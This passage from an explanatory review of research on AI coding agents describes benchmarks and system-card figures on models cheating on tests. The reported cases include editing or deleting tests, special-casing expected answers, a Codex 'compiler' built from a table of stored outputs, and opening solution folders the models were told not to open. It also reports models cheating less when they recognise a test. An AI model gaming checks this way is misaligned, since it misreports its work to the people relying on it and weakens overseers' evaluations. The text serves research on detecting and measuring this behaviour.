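Dipongkor and colleagues conclude that error handling is the weakest point in both languages. The Java contrast is striking, but the 86.0% comes from only 43 lines. The Python figure comes from more lines but is weaker evidence about error handling, because the tests also missed most of the ordinary code. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the project's existing tests ran none of the changed lines, whether or not those lines handled errors.

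This study had no human group, so it can't show whether people would have done better in the same projects. The nearest figures for human code come from *Exceptional Behaviors* (Hora and Fraser, 2026). Hora and Fraser ran the test suites of 25 well-known Python systems, including the web framework Flask and parts of Python's standard library, and recorded every exception. Of the 5,372 functions that the tests ran, 21.4% raised an exception at least once. Among those that did, the median function raised one in a tenth of its calls. For example, the tests call a calendar function 221 times and give it an invalid month only three times.

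The 21.4% and the 81.0% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that agents and people both leave about four fifths of their error handling untested. Many of the other 78.6% of functions may have no error handling to test. Hora and Fraser also counted only functions that some test had run, while the agents' figures include code that no test ran.

The one-in-ten figure measures the share of calls that lead to an exception, which is different from coverage. Suppose the shop's tests call `save_order` 100 times, and the database is down during one of those calls. The handler has run once, so Dipongkor and colleagues would count its lines as covered, while Hora and Fraser would record that 1% of the calls led to an exception. That low percentage doesn't necessarily mean the handler needs more tests, because one well-chosen failure may be enough.

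Exceptions can be part of a program's normal operation. A function in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, raised an exception in all 3,618 of its calls because that is how its loop ends.

A fair comparison would take newly added handlers from people and agents in the same repositories and measure what share of each group's handlers the tests run. Earlier studies of human code suggest that the share would be low for people. Hora and Fraser cite work by Lima and colleagues, who found that tests of Java libraries cover catch blocks less than other code. In a survey by Ebert and colleagues, most respondents' organisations had no tests aimed at error handling.

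## Models given tests they can cheat on

Researchers measure how often models cheat by giving them tasks that leave room for it, because merged pull requests don't show what an agent does when it can't make a test pass honestly. The rates depend heavily on the task. In 2026, four recent models cheated on at least 78% of the tasks in one benchmark and on at most 2% in another. The wording of the instructions can affect the rates as much as the task does.

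None of these studies gave people the same tasks, so they can't show whether models cheat more than people do.

### How to catch a model cheating

Suppose the shop's instructions say that an order's total is the price of the books plus delivery, and the test expects 30. A researcher can make the test contradict the instructions by changing the expected total to 31. No program can then follow the instructions and pass, so any pass is proof of cheating. Keeping both values has the same effect:

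```python
    assert database.find(7).total == 30
    assert database.find(7).total == 31
```

A researcher can also hide some of the tests. The model sees only the test for order number 7, and the researcher later runs the code on other orders. Code with a special case for number 7 will fail, but so will a genuine attempt with a bug, as Smith and colleagues found with students' programs.

The remaining method is to inspect what the model changed. A person, a program or a second model can tell code written just to pass the tests from an unintentional bug, but somebody first has to decide what counts as cheating.

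### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models contradictory tests. It used 103 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 bug fixes from SWE-bench, which draws on real Python projects. Each task had one version with a single wrong value in the tests and another with two conflicting assertions. The models could read and edit the tests, and they received a report of the failures after each submission. The instructions forbade changing the tests and told the models to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task.

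OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the bug-fix tasks whose tests contained a wrong value, but on only 2.9% of the contest problems with the same flaw. When the tests for bug-fix tasks contained conflicting assertions, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks, OpenAI's o3 on 49%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The models differed more in how they cheated than in how often. On the conflicting bug fixes, the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, in over 79% of cases. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that special-cased the tests, interfered with how results were compared, or returned different outputs for the same input.

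Some of the edits would be good maintenance in another setting, though adding a special case for the wrong value would not. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, reversed a wrong assertion and added a comment that correctly explained why the original could never hold. This broke an explicit instruction but improved the test.

Instructions greatly affected how often models cheated on the contest problems. With looser wording, GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of those with conflicting assertions. When the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test, the rate fell to 1%. The same change cut o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. Stricter wording had a much smaller effect on the bug fixes, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

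Letting models end a task by asking for human help worked better there, at least for OpenAI's models. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting bug fixes dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's dropped from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's changed much less. The students in Basten and colleagues' deadline game also became more honest when admitting a delay was likely to cost them less.

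Restricting access to the tests also reduced cheating. Making the tests read-only stopped the models from editing them, but not from writing special cases to pass them. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, though the models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

### Problems with an honest solution

Most real tests can be passed honestly. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026; first released in November 2025) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, along with test files they could read and edit. The researchers hid up to ten tests per problem, checked whether the test files had been edited, and had language models judge the finished code. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

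In 145 of the problems, the tests agreed with the task. The table shows what three agents did with these.

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote code around known test answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed a test file | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Used a shortcut that can't solve the general problem | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Made an honest attempt that was wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |

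A typical shortcut solves small inputs properly and returns 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues call this undesirable but don't count it as cheating. If they did, Claude Code's cheating rate would be 22.8% instead of 2.1%. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, also deleted the test script in another 3.4% of cases, apparently to tidy up, but only after its correct solution had passed.

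The other nine problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected some correct answers. Codex hard-coded known answers for four of the nine, Claude Code for three and Gemini CLI for two. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but these models cheated far more when an honest solution was likely to fail, which fits the *ImpossibleBench* results.

The study also shows that hidden tests are an imperfect way to detect cheating and shortcuts. Fourteen solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were cheating, three were shortcuts, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed both the visible and the hidden tests.

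Model judges did better on these short programs. GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the 145 clear problems and missed no known case. Larger projects are harder to judge, and on the bug fixes in *ImpossibleBench*, the judges caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating, partly because they accepted excuses such as a need to stay compatible with older versions.

### A compiler made of stored answers

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used hidden tests on much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for a simple data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, at about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features. The researchers ran Codex, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode about 2,000 times in total and measured the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates.

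One task was to write a compiler for the language C. A test gives the compiler a small C program, runs the result and checks the output. In one run, Codex avoided the work like this:

1. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard C compiler, and recorded what each one printed.
2. It stored these outputs in a 2,900-line table, each under a hash, a short code computed from the program's text.
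3. Its own "compiler" computed the hash of whatever program it received, looked up the output and produced a program that printed it.

In simplified Python, with two entries, the result would look like this:

```python
answers = {
    "a41f": "5",        # first visible test program
    "09c2": "hello",    # second visible test program
}

def compile(source):
    output = answers[hash_of(source)]
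    return program_that_prints(output)
```

The code looks up each C program in a table of stored answers instead of translating it. It has no answer for a program outside the table, even one that differs from a visible test only in adding 2 and 4 instead of 2 and 3. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A separate search program controlled the run and favoured whichever version had the best visible score, so it chose the table, which Codex had also written, over the compiler.

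Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the parts didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. The researchers count the whole gap between the two scores as "reward hacking", their term for scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose, even though the code doesn't special-case any test's input.

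Their main results therefore reflect incomplete software at least as much as cheating. Among the runs with the largest gaps, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Adding combined-feature tests to the visible set narrowed the database's gap from 35 points to 9 but widened the C compiler's by 25 points.

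Another compiler shows that an overlooked requirement can produce a gap between visible and hidden test scores without any cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 had written it under human supervision, using a different set of tests. It passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler accepted instead of rejecting, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The tests used in its development had contained no invalid programs. Nobody had developed the compiler against *SpecBench*'s visible tests, so it can't have been fitted to them, although Zhao and colleagues treat the 14.5-point gap as reward hacking under human guidance.

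### Weakened tests and special-casing in training

A total cheating rate doesn't show whether a model weakened the tests or wrote code that special-cases them. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, separates the two by sorting suspicious behavior on software tasks into seven categories. "Test-oracle tampering" covers changes to tests, expected outputs and skip labels, so it includes disabling and loosening tests. "Visible-test overfitting" covers code specialized to the inputs or expected results of tests the model can see, including special-casing. The other categories include looking up the finished fix and interfering with the system that runs the tests.

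An automated review of one Qwen model's training attempts gave these figures:

| Behavior | Share of attempts | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Test-oracle tampering | 3.69% | 47% |
| Visible-test overfitting | 30.00% | 52% |
| All attempts | 100% | 60% |

Overfitting was about eight times as common as tampering, but both categories are broad. The paper's example of tampering is an agent that added a new test file to reproduce a bug. Developers do this routinely, although this agent had just noted that it must not touch the tests. In the example of overfitting, an agent made a date library treat its default settings differently because the visible tests expected that. So the 30% is better read as the share of attempts that deserved a closer look.

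Attempts that showed either behavior passed less often than average. Wang and colleagues suggest that they had already removed much of the benefit of cheating by making the training tasks more secure. The model may also have turned to these methods mainly when it was stuck.

When the researchers penalized suspicious behavior during training, mainly looking up finished fixes, the share of flagged attempts on three benchmarks fell from 38% to 1.3%, and the share that passed without being flagged rose from 40% to 61%. They used the same kind of monitor to assign the penalties and to measure the results, so any cheating it missed counted as honest work. Even so, the result suggests that these rates depend partly on how models are trained.

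### Outdated tests that still pass

An agent can leave a project badly tested without cheating. Suppose a shop raises its delivery charge from 6 euros to 7. A test that expects a total of 30 will fail, and the agent will update it. A test loosened to `total > 0` will still pass, so nothing prompts the agent to look at it.

In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the new product code and the old tests from 314 past changes to ten Java projects, and asked them to update the tests. They used the original developers' edits as the answer key. They tested seven combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3 Codex.

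The researchers used F1 to score how well the agents located the tests that needed work. F1 combines the share of the developers' changes that an agent found with the share of the agent's changes that were on the developers' list. A perfect score is 100%.

| What the developers had done | Average F1 | Average quality score for the agents' edits |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired a test that failed | 59.9% | 72.7% |
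| Updated a test that still passed | 35.8% | 65.0% |
| Added a missing test | 52.9% | 60.7% |

The agents had the most trouble finding outdated tests that still passed, and found about 42% of them. Missing tests were the hardest to write. One of the outdated tests was in jsoup, a library that reads web pages. Its developers had changed where the output breaks into lines, but the test removed all line breaks before comparing, so it passed either way. The developers changed the test to compare the exact output. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode all repaired the failing tests in the same change but left this one alone.

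Shang and colleagues blame a habit of running the tests, fixing whatever fails and stopping when everything passes. Codex's log from the jsoup task fits that description. But the scores don't show that people would do better. Another developer given the same change might also choose different tests than the original author did, and the benchmark would mark every difference as an error.

### Rates from developers and for newer models

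AI developers report some rates of their own in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's figures for 2025 appear in Gabor and colleagues' comparison. Those for 2026 come from *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Tasks | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | Coding tasks that invite cheating | 5% by hidden tests, 14% by an automated classifier |
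| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | The same | 1% by either method |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Impossible coding tasks | 45.0%, or 37.5% with an instruction not to cheat |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | The same as for Opus 4.6 | 37.5%, or 20.0% with the instruction |

The later tasks had no honest solution, so the rise from 1% to 37.5% doesn't mean that Anthropic's models became less honest. Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always help. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6's cheating rate was 24.0% without that instruction and 31.6% with it. In 2025, the independent evaluator METR found cheating in 18 of 789 attempts (2.3%) by OpenAI's GPT-5.

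*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) compares newer models from several developers. It adds a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 programming tasks, with a note saying that nobody should explore the folder. The table shows how often each model opened those files under three of the five prompts.

| Model | No added instruction | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
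|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

Opening a file counted as cheating even if the model didn't use the contents, and copying a solution differs from weakening or special-casing a test. Still, four of the five models cheated less the more precisely the prompt ruled out the cheat, as models did in *ImpossibleBench*.

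Roth and colleagues also ran all of these models except Gemini on the two older benchmarks. The four cheated on 78% to 100% of *ImpossibleBench* tasks and at most 2% of *EvilGenie* tasks. They don't report which *ImpossibleBench* prompt they used, and changing the prompt alone had cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. GLM-5.2 cheated the most of the four with the planted folder and the least on *ImpossibleBench*, so a single cheating rate isn't enough to rank models by honesty.

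The newest figures are preliminary results from an unfinished benchmark of tasks with planted shortcuts, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on average, mostly in two of the environments, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30%.

### Models that recognise a test

Fable's low average may partly reflect an ability to recognize planted shortcuts. In one environment where it did cheat, peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). Fable 5.2 also exploited weaknesses that nobody had planted in a regular benchmark task.

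Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the model's automated behavior audits, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). These audits aren't limited to coding. Cheema objects that the card barely estimates how far, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behavior. A low rate of cheating in a staged test could therefore understate cheating in ordinary work.

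A high cheating rate on a benchmark can overstate how often a model cheats in daily use, because the researcher decides how often honest work fails the tests. If one in 200 of a company's tasks has a test that contradicts the instructions, and a model cheats on 54% of those tasks and 1% of the rest, its overall rate is about 1.3%. Estimating cheating in daily use therefore requires knowing how common such tests are, which none of these benchmarks measures. The benchmarks also count only ways of getting past tests, so they give no rate for swallowed errors.

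### The missing human group

Without a human comparison group, even a 100% cheating rate doesn't show that the defect is more common in models than in people, because people might cheat just as often on the same task. Kratzke's estimate for students doesn't provide that comparison, because the students couldn't edit the tests and their beginners' exercises could be solved without cheating. The supervised C compiler in *SpecBench* comes closest to a human comparison, but a model wrote its code.

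It is hard to guess what people would do with an *ImpossibleBench* task. An experienced developer might report the faulty test, or correct it in spite of the instructions. A contractor who earns money only for passing work might add a special case. A fair experiment would give experienced programmers, working without AI tools, the same bug fixes as the models, and match the conditions:

- Both groups get the same instructions, the same access to the tests, and the same number of attempts, with a report of the failures after each.
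- Both can report a faulty test, at the same cost to their score.
- Most of the tasks are solvable, and each person gets only one impossible task, since anyone who has met one will look out for the next.
- Reviewers who don't know who wrote the code sort the results into honest work, weakened tests and special cases.

People would need more time than models to learn an unfamiliar project, so a ten-minute limit like the one in *EvilGenie* would mostly measure how fast they read and type.

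The reward is the hardest condition to match between programmers and models. A model gains nothing from passing tests during the experiment, but its training may have rewarded passing them many thousands of times. The researchers could pay half the programmers a bonus for each pass and the other half a flat fee, and tell half the models that only passes count. If the bonus greatly increased cheating among the programmers, a comparison with unpaid volunteers would make models look worse than they are.

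A study comparing how often models and people cheat on impossible tasks could be fairly small if the difference is large. If models cheated on 54% of the tasks and people on 30%, about 62 attempts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If people cheated on 45%, each group would need about 480 attempts. These estimates hold only if the attempts are independent, and 62 attempts by one model are more like repeated attempts by one programmer than single attempts by 62 programmers. The researchers would need several models and many different tasks, and the result would still apply only to the models they tested.
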